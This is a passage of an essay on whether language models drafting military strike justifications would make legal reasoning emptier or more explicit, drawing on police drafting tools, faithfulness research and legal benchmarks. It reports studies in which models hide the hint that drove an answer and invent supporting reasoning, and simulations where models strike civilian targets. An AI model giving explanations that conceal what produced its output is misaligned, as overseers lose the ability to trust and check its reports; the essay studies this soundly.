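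In a British trial of a different tool, Hertfordshire police used a program called ADA to draft witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, reported that ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. They were evaluating a first version, and they thought the longer calls might partly reflect greater care with the witness. Still, neither trial found that a drafting tool saved time when officers checked the drafts. A strike cell that adopts one to go faster may save time by checking the drafts less.

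### What happens to the first draft

Nobody knows how much officers usually change the model's drafts, because Draft One did not save them for its first year and a half. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, the draft was gone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published these findings in July 2025 after obtaining police records and Axon manuals. An Axon product manager told a round table that the deletion was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports officers had written with the tool.

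If such a report contains a false statement, an investigator cannot tell whether the model or the officer wrote it. An officer who lied could therefore blame the software, and one who signed without reading could claim to have edited the draft carefully.

California responded with a law, which its governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. FindLaw reproduces the text, which applies from 2026. Each department must have a policy with these requirements:

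- the report names the AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of it;
- the officer signs to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

The department must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement.

Axon has since added a setting that saves first drafts, but it is off until a department turns it on. Even when the draft is saved, Draft One does not store what the officer typed or dictated before the model wrote it, and the California law does not mention such notes. If the draft contains a detail missing from the transcript, a reviewer cannot tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up.

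The law also doesn't cover the standing instructions. Adams told RTI International that a drafted report depends on the transcript, the vendor's instructions and the underlying model, and that the police can inspect only the transcript. In a strike file, an investigator would want to know whether the model was instructed to look for problems or to write a paragraph that would pass review.

### Detail costs nothing

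The first premise is that stock phrases are easy to recognize. A superior who reads "no civilians observed" for the hundredth time has some reason to be wary. A model can give every entry its own times, street names and considerations without extra effort, which removes that reason.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half the officers in a unit look carefully before they write. The careful officers include a specific observation about civilians in 80% of their entries, and the others in only 10%, because finding one takes effort. An entry with such an observation then has an 89% chance of coming from a careful officer. If a model puts an observation into 95% of everyone's entries, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for an entry picked at random. Even if every observation is accurate, including one is no longer evidence that the officer looked.

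Sometimes the detail is also false. The log of early errors in the Hertfordshire trial includes "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness had not described anyone. In another draft, the model wrote that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view, but the witness had mentioned neither. English courts expect identification evidence to cover visibility and obstructions, so the model had probably filled in what such statements usually contain, producing boilerplate that reads like a memory. A strike annotation with "clear weather, unobstructed view of the courtyard" would pass the transfer test and the check test unless somebody looked up the weather.

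The Hertfordshire results also count against the premise, because the model's text was often vaguer than a person's. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared statements that an officer and the model had written from the same interview. The officer wrote "Sunday 18th February 2024", where the model wrote "On a Sunday morning". The model's account of the husband's overdose was longer than the officer's but gave no date. The developers also found it easier to prevent invented details as the trial went on. A better tool could attach a source to every detail so that a reader could check it quickly.

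So models do not reliably produce richer entries than a diligent officer. But a reader can still infer little from the detail in a model's draft about whether the person who signed it had thought about the strike.

### A justification for whatever was chosen

The second premise is that a model that has to justify a chosen strike will write a justification whether or not the facts support one. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers include an answer in an exam question as a hint. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, reports that models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer and do not mention the hint.

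Ordinary instructions can encourage this. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the default instruction to models answering multiple-choice questions was "Make sure your reasoning supports your final answer choice." That is reasonable when the model picks the answer, because it asks for reasoning that matches the result. In a strike file, someone else has usually made the decision, so the same instruction tells the model to write text supporting it.

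People also start from a conclusion and look for reasons to support it. The controller at Uruzgan looked for grounds to attack, and a junior lawyer told to write up an approved strike knows what the paragraph has to conclude. But a lawyer who cannot find a good reason may feel uneasy, take longer or call someone. A model can produce a fluent paragraph within seconds even when the case is weak, and the commander cannot tell from the prose that it was.

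The better reply is that designers can withhold the conclusion from the model. Kulkarni and colleagues report that Axon did this. The officer enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, but the software does not use them to write the draft, so that the text avoids "conclusory statements" about the suspect. A military tool could withhold the fact that a commander had approved the strike. It could also print a gap, such as "INSERT: how long did the crew watch the house?", where the file has no answer.

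Withholding the conclusion from a model is difficult. According to the 2026 guide, a draft within Axon's own records systems includes whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report, which could include the charge. A target file contains many similar clues, such as the building's target number, its priority, and the notes analysts wrote to explain why it belonged on the list. A model could infer from these what the reader wants, even if it never sees the word "approved".

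The experiments used exam questions, so they show that the tendency exists but not how often it would appear with real strike files. The premise is still sound for a tool that is only ever asked for justifications, because that is all it can produce.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The third premise concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the output. Suppose the file marks the workshop as a top priority. That mark might lead a model to conclude that the expected harm is not excessive, but the model might then write that its reason was that the street is empty at night. The street may well be empty, but if that fact played no part, the model would have reached the same conclusion with families living there.

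Researchers first demonstrated this in 2023. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice questions or suggested a wrong answer, and found that models changed their answers without mentioning the cause. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts how Lanham and colleagues tested the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes and rephrasing it. If adding a mistake to the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

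Later experiments used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two such models on questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For many kinds of hint the rate was lower, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the result as less than 20%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is a poor guide to whether an explanation gives the real reasons, as it is in a strike record.

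Planted hints are artificial, and tests without them give milder results. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and checked whether they argued for "Yes" both times. GPT-4o mini gave such contradictory answers to 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites this study as evidence of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, and also describes a subtler failure in which the chain of thought contains nothing false but omits an important part of the decision.

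The measured size of the problem depends on the test, because different tests of faithfulness can give different results on the same data, as *Lie to Me* (2026) points out. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to speak up in a conversation, found one reason for this. Researchers often disturb a chain of thought and count how often the decision flips, but disturbing the format can flip the decision by itself. When the experimenters compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, they found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect, so the explanations weren't empty, though they didn't fully account for the decisions.

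*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work finding that models tend to reason faithfully when they need the reasoning to get the answer, which is a good argument in defence of model reasoning. On a hard problem, a model uses the written steps as working memory, and a wrong step leads to a wrong result. When a model could answer immediately, the steps may play no part in producing the answer, and some models keep writing long after they have reached one. A legal annotation is probably closer to the easy case, because nearly every such paragraph ends with "the expected harm is not excessive", and a model can produce that conclusion without a long calculation.

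Training may make models' explanations more reliable. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method much like the change test. Researchers alter the facts presented as decisive in a chain of thought, put them in a new prompt, and check whether the model behaves as its explanation implied. They can then reward the model when it does. The percentages above also come from models well over a year old, so they should not be read as rates for current systems.

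A more basic difficulty arises when a commander chose the strike and a model writes the reasons. Even a perfectly faithful model could report only how it arrived at its own text. It has no information about why the commander chose the workshop unless somebody provides it. Its paragraph might list four good reasons for the strike, none of which the commander had in mind, and the record would then misstate the legally relevant judgment.

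### Whether readers check less

The fourth premise is that readers take fluent, specific text as a sign of thought and check it less. Explanations could instead help readers catch mistakes, and controlled experiments have found both effects.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate overall. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied 308 people who used a language model's answers. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on the incorrect ones when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

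*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found a clearer benefit. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI proposed routes through mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route much easier to check than to work out. When checking was still laborious, people tended to accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced over-reliance by making people commit to an answer or wait before seeing the AI's, but participants disliked the designs that worked best.

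A proportionality paragraph combines claims that are quick to check with claims that are not. If it cites minute 14 of the video for "nobody in the yard", a superior can check that in seconds. A superior can't quickly check "the military advantage is substantial", or "no civilians live nearby" if the evidence is ten hours of footage. Explanations in a strike file would therefore probably help superiors check the small facts but do little to help them check the judgment that matters most.

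The closest test with professional reviewers only partly supports the premise. In a 2026 experiment, Adams and co-authors showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had been approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports, but they rated them lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

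That result needs some caution because the ratings measure how accurate a report seemed, not how well it matched the recording. Accuracy was also one of six qualities compared, so a single result at p = 0.038 could be due to chance. All six comparisons pointed the same way, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on several qualities at once.

The supervisors' decisions are more worrying than their ratings. They approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, so they were hardly rubber-stamping, but they approved the AI-assisted reports as often as the others despite rating them lower and finding them less complete. One would expect less complete reports from a tool that uses audio but not video. For a strike file, the equivalent would be a lawyer who senses that a draft is thin but clears it at the usual rate. Axon's own study does not settle the question. Its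 24 experts preferred the terminology and coherence of AI-assisted reports, but accuracy was not among the qualities that Kulkarni and colleagues list.

Draft One's safeguards show how hard it is to make people check a draft. An officer who deletes the trained squirrels has read the draft, but anyone can tell the squirrels are wrong without knowing what happened. The errors that matter are harder to spot. In the Hertfordshire case, the officer recorded that the husband had knocked the phone out of the witness's hand, while the model wrote that he took it and ended the call. Both versions read well, and a reader could tell which was right only by checking the interview. Some Draft One users cannot make that kind of check, because when a department creates a new user role, the default settings let people in it read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch the video.

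Signing a draft may also leave a weaker memory than writing one. Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, both told RTI International that officers remember what they write better than what they review. Quinn fears that an officer will testify, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it". An inquiry into a strike would face the same problem, because it depends on asking the commander and the lawyer what they expected at the time.

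Woodcock and Dorsey expect conditions in war to be worse, because speed and easy natural-language interfaces push staff towards approving what the system gives them. They have not measured this, but their argument fits the experiments. People check when checking is quick and easy, and a high rate of strikes leaves less time for each check.

### What old files teach

The last premise is that a model that learns from past files will learn their stock phrases. Berghammer explained that vendors adapt general models to police data, and VISIMO described doing the same with targeting packages. A military archive would contain many stock phrases, such as "tactically manoeuvred" or the coalition's statement that all feasible precautions were taken.

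The conclusions are a bigger problem than the phrases. An archive of completed strikes contains few refusals, because a strike that a lawyer stopped may never have become a full file. Suppose 990 of 1,000 past annotations end with "not excessive" and the rest are refusals. A model that ended every draft with "not excessive" would miss all ten refusals but still match the archive 99% of the time, and a developer who measured only that match would think it excellent. The archive has another bias if staff repaired weak reports before filing them, as a former British soldier described. The model would then learn which wording passes review, but the original accounts would be missing from its training data.

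Approved drafts would eventually join the archive and become examples for later drafts. If officers accept a phrase because it is harmless, the software will find it more often when it next searches for similar files.

The police evidence for this premise is thin, and some of it suggests a different conclusion. ADA's statements did not read like police prose. Linguistic software classed them as "academic prose" six times as often as it did officers' statements, and the model used words such as "insidious" that the witness had never said. Officers' statements also varied more on every measure of style that Walley and Glasspoole-Bird used. So the model wrote in a uniform style of its own, probably from its general training. A model may replace one set of stock phrases with another that military readers have not yet learned to distrust.

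Developers can also choose what a model learns from. They could leave out the formulaic conclusions, keep the careful narratives that appear in many coalition files, and add strikes that lawyers stopped or changed. Adding those strikes would require a record of refusals, which few forces seem to keep. The premise is therefore a good prediction only if developers carelessly build the tool from whatever files exist.

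### Asked to justify or asked to assess

Whether model drafting makes empty reasons worse depends largely on what the officer asks for. The officer might tell the model, "Write the proportionality paragraph for the approved strike on the workshop," or might instead ask, "Does this file support a finding that the expected harm is not excessive? Give the entry behind each fact and list what the file does not show."

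The second premise depends almost entirely on this difference. If the officer asks for a justification, a model that answers "the file does not support this" has failed to do what the officer asked, but the same answer is acceptable if the officer asks for an assessment. The premise about old files partly depends on the difference too. An archive of approved strikes is a collection of justifications, and a model with only those examples may justify the strike even when the officer asks for an assessment.

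Even when a model is asked for an assessment, detail in the record is still not a sign of effort, and a busy superior still has no more time to check it, though an entry number beside each fact would make invented details easier to catch. The faithfulness problem becomes more serious. A model's own reasons have no bearing on why a strike happened if it only writes up the commander's decision, but they do if the commander relies on its assessment. An explanation that leaves out the influence of a priority mark would then mislead everyone who reads the file.

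The evidence is strongest that detail in a model's draft is little indication of how careful the person who signed it was, and that a tool asked only for justifications will supply them for bad strikes as well as good ones. Unfaithful explanations are well documented in experiments, but how often they occur in current models and in this kind of work is uncertain. Readers sometimes doubt fluent text, but their doubts may not change what they approve.

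An officer can also turn an assessment into a justification by asking the model again. If the first answer is that the file does not show who lives beside the workshop, the officer can reword the request, drop the awkward note or generate more drafts until one is favourable. A record that keeps only the accepted draft would contain one careful assessment and no trace of the other drafts. California's rule about the first draft would expose some of this, but a strike record would need to include every draft and the prompt that produced it.

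## The argument that model drafting could make reasoning more explicit

The case for model drafting starts with the old records, which contain little information. In February 2019 the US-led coalition used one sentence to reject 30 allegations of civilian deaths. A model is unlikely to write anything less informative, and it is fast enough to set out the facts, doubts and alternatives for every strike.

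In several released cases, somebody had noticed the important fact before the strike. One participant in a planning meeting believed that the ten children near a suspected chemical weapons site in West Mosul lived there. A screener warned that three people of unknown age had climbed into a truck that ISIS fighters were using. Software reportedly prompted staff to verify the old intelligence behind the Minab strike. An officer typing a line about precautions might never see a warning in a chat log or a database. A model that reads all the material on a target could put any recorded warning in the paragraph that the commander reads.

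Staff cannot do this checking by hand at the pace of the Iran campaign, but a force could run many copies of a model at once. Faster checking could also change what the law requires, since an attacker must take feasible precautions. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the standard a force must meet by making further precautions feasible. If a model can find an old warning in seconds, lack of time becomes a weaker excuse for missing it.

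The Pentagon has reported a gain of this kind. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage, which cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. The centre's staff also fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, leaving fewer people to use the time saved.

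### Four designs

Four designs would make a model more likely to assess a strike than to justify it. A force could combine them. Civilian tools already have parts of these designs. Draft One, for example, leaves blanks for missing details.

In a record with dated sources, the software blocks any factual claim without a source and time. "Nobody in the yard" would need a link to the video and the minutes it covers. This would also help investigators, who must judge a commander on the information available at the time even though they know how the strike turned out. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience for biases in such judgments. Dates let a reviewer separate what staff knew before the strike from what they learned afterwards, though they do not eliminate bias. Software can confirm that a link works, but a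 person still has to check that the video supports the claim.

Another design has the model write the strongest case against the strike before it writes the case for it, because the officer who built the target file may want approval and be slow to see the file's weak points. In a reply printed with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), the Israeli law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests asking how many of our own civilians' deaths we would accept as justified if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. A model could prompt every planner with that question. But if it writes "civilians may be present" every time, the objections become boilerplate too. Each objection should therefore cite something in the file, and the commander should answer it in writing.

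The most restrictive design bars the model from reaching a conclusion. Where the officer expects "not excessive", the draft lists the information missing from the file. Somebody then has to find that information or record a decision to go ahead without it. The list depends on the model's instructions. A model told to check for people and weapon effects, but not for stored explosives, might have found nothing missing at Hawija.

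An audit checks finished files for wording that staff copied or that does not change with the facts. It comes too late to affect the strikes it examines, but it can show a headquarters which of its stock phrases no longer carry information.

### The farmhouse strike as a structured record

The invented strike on a shed behind a farmhouse shows how the first three designs would work together, with the model filling in every row except the last.

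| Item | Entry | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mortar rounds in the shed | Two source reports, the later one three days old |
| People seen today | Nobody in the yard; no view into the house | Drone video, 14:05 to 14:17 |
| People seen yesterday | Three children in the yard | Another crew's log, yesterday afternoon |
| Expected harm | Two civilian deaths | Collateral damage estimate, using the standard figure for a house of this size; takes no account of the children |
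| Expected advantage | No mortar fire tonight on the bridge where our engineers are working | Intelligence summary, this morning |
| Time limit | A truck will collect the rounds at 15:00 | None found |
| Precautions | Smallest warhead that will go through the shed roof, aimed at the side away from the house | Weapon plan, 14:20 |
| Missing facts | Where the children are now; whether the rounds are still in the shed | |
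| Case against | We could strike the truck on the road, away from the house, after it collects the rounds. No entry shows that planners considered this. | |
| Cancel if | Anyone enters the yard, or the truck has already left | |
| Is the expected harm excessive, and why? | *The commander writes this entry* | |

A careful officer's annotation for the same strike already contained most of these facts, so the table adds little information, but it makes the gaps harder to miss. The officer wrote that the crew could not watch for longer because a truck was due at 15:00, and a reader would probably accept that. The truck is the only reason to hurry, but its entry in the table's source column is "None found".

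The suggestion about the road may be a bad one, because the road might run through a village or the crew might lose the truck under trees. But if it is sound, the strike on the shed breaks the rule on precautions, even if two deaths would not be excessive. Kremnitzer recommends a similar order of questions: how much harm to expect, what specific advantage the attack would realistically bring, whether it would achieve that advantage, and whether a less harmful option, including waiting, would do as well. The commander weighs the advantage against the lives at risk only after answering these questions.

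### Auditing for copied wording and changed facts

A text-similarity search finds passages that share wording. The simplest method breaks each passage into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. It then divides the number of sequences two passages share by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. A score of 1 means they contain the same sequences, and 0 means they have none in common.

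The sentence "no civilians observed near the target before the strike" has seven three-word sequences. Replacing "target" with "building" changes three of them, so the two versions share four of ten distinct sequences and score 0.4. One changed word matters much less in a longer passage. Two 100-word paragraphs that differ by one word in the middle would usually score about 0.94. Before comparing files, an auditor would replace dates, grid references and place names with a neutral marker, so that a template filled in with different details does not look original.

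Counting shared words will miss a paraphrase such as "the crew saw no noncombatants in the vicinity". To find paraphrases, the auditor can use a language model that turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Catching paraphrases matters more once models write the drafts, because a model can word the same empty reason in many ways.

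Similar wording does not prove that anything is wrong, so the auditor has to compare the wording with the facts. If 400 files have nearly the same paragraph on precautions but surveillance times ranging from two minutes to ten hours, that paragraph does not depend on how long anyone watched. A repeated phrase may still be informative if it appears only in files with at least an hour of video.

The changed-fact audit applies the change test directly. Nobody can rerun an officer's decision, but an auditor can give a model the same file with one fact altered, provided the force has kept the prompt and the model version. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor should run each file many times. Suppose the original farmhouse file produces "not excessive" in 18 of 20 drafts, and the same file with expected deaths raised from two to nine produces it in 17 of 20. The conclusion then barely depends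 on the number of deaths, even if the drafts seem to discuss it carefully.

The auditor should also change facts that ought to make no difference, such as the priority that planners gave the target. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did this with the nationality of the two sides. In one scenario, Saudi forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Yemeni civilians die. A second version swaps the countries. The model correctly found a severe violation of the law and a likely war crime both times. But when Yemen was the attacker, it added a comment on who Yemen's armed forces really are. A single pair of answers is little evidence of how often this happens, but a drafting tool that raised extra doubts about one side's strikes would need fixing.

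The changed-fact audit tests only the model. If the commander had already chosen the strike, the audit can show that the presence of children affects the draft, but not that it affected the commander's decision. For files written by people, the nearest equivalent is an exercise in which two groups of planners receive versions of the same file that differ in one fact. That would test the staff's habits, though not any past decision.

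### Whether models can apply the law

The designs also depend on how well models apply the law of armed conflict. Early results were alarming. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to bombing a hospital. At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7% of runs with Gemini, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7% with Llama. The average simulated civilian toll of strikes on civilian and dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

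Those models are several generations old, and playing a country at war is a different task from checking a file. Drinkall also scored only the models' actions and left their written reasoning for later research. The results are a warning against letting a model choose targets, but weak evidence about how it would draft a legal annotation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, used a test that more closely resembled a strike file. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and counted how often the recommended action respected each legal constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31% of the time. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations. Models usually went wrong because they failed to identify that a rule applied, which supports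 making them list the rules first. Five of the models could reason at length before answering, and their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when they did.

The experimenters also removed sentences from the scenarios at random. Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the sentences missing, and to 0.52 with 60% missing. Beyond 40%, the models did not reliably become cautious or ask for more information. If troop numbers remained but the details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, they often just compared the numbers. Conflicting reports lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score more than missing sentences did, to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the details. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the other.

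At the farmhouse, one crew saw three children and another saw nobody. A model drafting the record might mention only the second report. Developers cannot count on a model to raise doubts unprompted, so they have to design the software to flag missing facts.

Three of the nine models also did the scoring, using checklists from military law experts. Li and colleagues tested this method on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, five models matched the human experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time on average and judged 6.2% of the lawful decisions unlawful. Without them, those figures were 71.1% and 20%. A force that uses a model to audit its strike files would benefit from having lawyers write the questions.

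In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students compared its written reasoning with the Court's in 22 cases. The model nearly always covered the four steps of the legal test but was weaker on the last, whether the restriction was proportionate. In one Turkish case, a prison had withheld photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for hidden messages. The model covered the proportionality step but missed this practical problem.

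That case is a useful warning for strike records, because proportionality in targeting also depends on practical knowledge, such as how long a crew can follow a truck. But the students' average scores for thoroughness were about 4 or higher out of 5, and the model, unlike the Court, did not have the two sides' arguments.

The results on citations partly support the record with dated sources. The model invented no paragraph numbers, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case where the Court cited about 13, so a superior would have to work out which sources mattered. Better reasoning also did not go with more accurate predictions. The model predicted the Court's decision correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions, and guessing "violation" every time would have been right in 77%. Its reasoning was almost as thorough when its prediction was wrong as when it was right.

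A changed-fact experiment on war crimes suggests a different risk. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, whereas the human judges had been marginally influenced by the defendant's character, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Ignoring sympathy for a defendant may be a virtue, but the nearest thing to precedent in a strike file is the record of past approvals, and a model that gave them as much weight would tend to approve the next strike.

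None of these experiments included a commander who had ten minutes to read a draft. As Shoker and Dorsey point out, AI companies do not test compliance with the law of armed conflict before deciding that a model is safe to sell. They argue that states should test the whole arrangement, including the staff, the data and the time pressure. Even if a model passed a legal exam, tired officers could still sign its drafts without reading them.

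### How far experts disagree

Testing a model against experts assumes that the experts agree. To find out whether they do, Statman and colleagues surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. They described attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a fairly small airbase, and stated that no less harmful attack would bring the same advantage. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could say that the attack must not kill any civilians, say that almost any number of deaths was acceptable, or name a maximum.

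| Group | Headquarters: median maximum | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median maximum | Airbase: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| US public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

These figures cover only the people who named a number. A quarter of those academics would have accepted no more than 50 deaths in the attack on the headquarters, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. A few very large answers pulled the academics' average up to 2,027. American academics and officers generally allowed more deaths than their colleagues from other countries, and agreed with one another less.

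The experts understood the rule. Most avoided the two extreme answers, and on average both academics and officers allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, which the public did not reliably do. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* had earlier studied whether legal experts follow the structure of proportionality analysis or let irrelevant preferences influence them, and Statman and colleagues cite related work that found experts sensitive to the relevant considerations. The experts' judgments therefore pass the change test but still differ tenfold. Giving fact-dependent reasons opens a judgment to review, but reviewers may still disagree about it.

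The experiment may overstate disagreement over a real strike. Kremnitzer suspects that participants valued the targets differently, which a fuller file would partly correct. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also accept that experts can reliably identify extreme cases, and that the treaty's drafters may have meant only those by "excessive". But more facts would not settle everything. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can say what number would convert military value into permitted deaths. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues' *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the English version of the study, concludes that civilians may be poorly protected even when both sides try to follow the rule.

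Some of the disagreement probably comes from values that a target file does not contain. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept unintended civilian deaths in both real and fictional wars.

Explicit reasons could reveal such differences. For example, a commander and a lawyer might each write the last entry in the farmhouse record separately. The commander would accept the deaths of all three children to protect the engineers on the bridge, but the lawyer would not accept even one death while there is another chance at the truck. A superior can see that they agree about the facts but disagree about how to weigh them, and has to decide between them.

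If both instead sign one model-written paragraph that calls two deaths "not excessive", the record won't show that they disagreed. The draft could also shift their views. When Statman and colleagues first asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians, that figure influenced the maximum that academics and members of the public then named. They found no such effect among officers, which is mildly reassuring.

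Asking several models for a draft might not restore the missing view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 law exam answers. The examiners and models broadly agreed where the marking rules were clear, but the rules did not cover correct answers that omitted the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models marked as the two examiners did or came close, and none consistently marked as the third did. Models from different companies could likewise agree about a strike even when careful lawyers would disagree.

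The simplest remedy is to have the commander and the lawyer write their own assessments before either sees the model's. That takes longer, but they then weigh the facts themselves and use the model only to gather them.

### Users learn what the tool wants

When a tool shows officers what an entry lacks, they also learn what to type. Australian soldiers learned what to write from their legal officers, and software could speed up that learning because it gives every user the same prompt within seconds.

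The flag for missing facts is the design most open to this objection, because after a few rejections for "no observation time", an officer will know to enter one. Dated sources offer the best protection, since a claim of ten hours' surveillance fails if the linked video lasts twelve minutes. They protect less well if a crew records an hour of video of the wrong side of the house, and they can't confirm facts that exist only in someone's account, such as whether a man reached for a weapon.

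If the model must make a case against the strike, officers may learn to leave awkward facts out of the file so that it has less to object to. The software should therefore draw directly on the video log and the chat, without waiting for the officer to choose what to upload. A similarity audit can later detect some of this adaptation. If a phrase appears in 5% of files before the tool is introduced and 70% a few months later, either the staff have changed how they work or they have learned what wording the software accepts. The changed-fact audit can't detect the problem, because a model can respond correctly to facts that an officer made up.

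### Explicit reasons as evidence against the writer

An honest record can be used in court, so an institution that expects lawsuits may prefer the stock phrase "all feasible precautions taken". The same concern can influence a product, as when Axon chose not to keep first drafts because it wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches".

The legal danger may be smaller than officers fear, at least for the weighing itself. Amichai Cohen, another Israeli law professor who replied to Statman and colleagues, writes that international criminal courts have convicted few people of breaking the proportionality rule, and no one for excessive harm alone. Those convicted had also failed to take precautions. Cohen would therefore focus on the process: gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, warning civilians, giving the decision to the people with the most information, and investigating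 afterwards. A commander who took these steps has good reason to want them recorded.

Dated sources help that commander because they can show that a mistake was reasonable on the information available, but they also count against a commander who skipped a check, as they should. The case against the strike creates the most exposure, because any future prosecutor could use it as a list of objections that the commander had read. The list is a defence if the commander wrote a good answer to each objection, but few people can write good answers in two minutes. A flag for missing facts creates similar exposure, because it proves that the commander knew what was missing.

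No design removes the institution's motive to stay vague. A force could keep the records secret, which would protect candour inside the headquarters, but outsiders would still get only short press releases. An audit might be easier to accept if it reported on units instead of individuals. But a finding that 400 files share the same boilerplate paragraph would embarrass the commanders who have to approve the audit, so someone outside their chain of command would need the power to order it.

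### Whether the reason is the commander's own

The legal test is what the commander expected, and a paragraph drafted by a model may give reasons the commander never had. Courts face a similar problem with judgments. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines judging in which language models help write the opinion while the judge keeps control of the reasoning and responsibility for the decision. The objections it considers include doubts about procedure and legitimacy as well as accuracy.

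Commanders have always signed papers that their staff wrote, so authorship alone cannot determine whether the reasons in a record are the commander's. A commander adopts a draft's reasons by reading them, finding them convincing and then ordering the strike, but not if the draft arrives after the order, even if every word of it is true. The record should therefore show when the commander opened the draft and when the commander approved the strike.

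The flag for missing facts best answers this objection, because the model leaves the conclusion blank and the commander has to write it. A case against the strike also helps if the commander answers it personally. Two clumsy lines, such as "Can't hit the truck, road goes past the school", are better evidence of the commander's thinking than a polished page. Officers could copy those lines from last week's file or ask another model to write them. A similarity search would find the copied lines but might miss lines another model wrote.

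Dated sources show where the facts came from, but not which of them mattered to the commander. The changed-fact audit is even less useful here, because it might prove that the model's reasoning depends on the children in the yard even if the commander never thought about them.

### More text without more review

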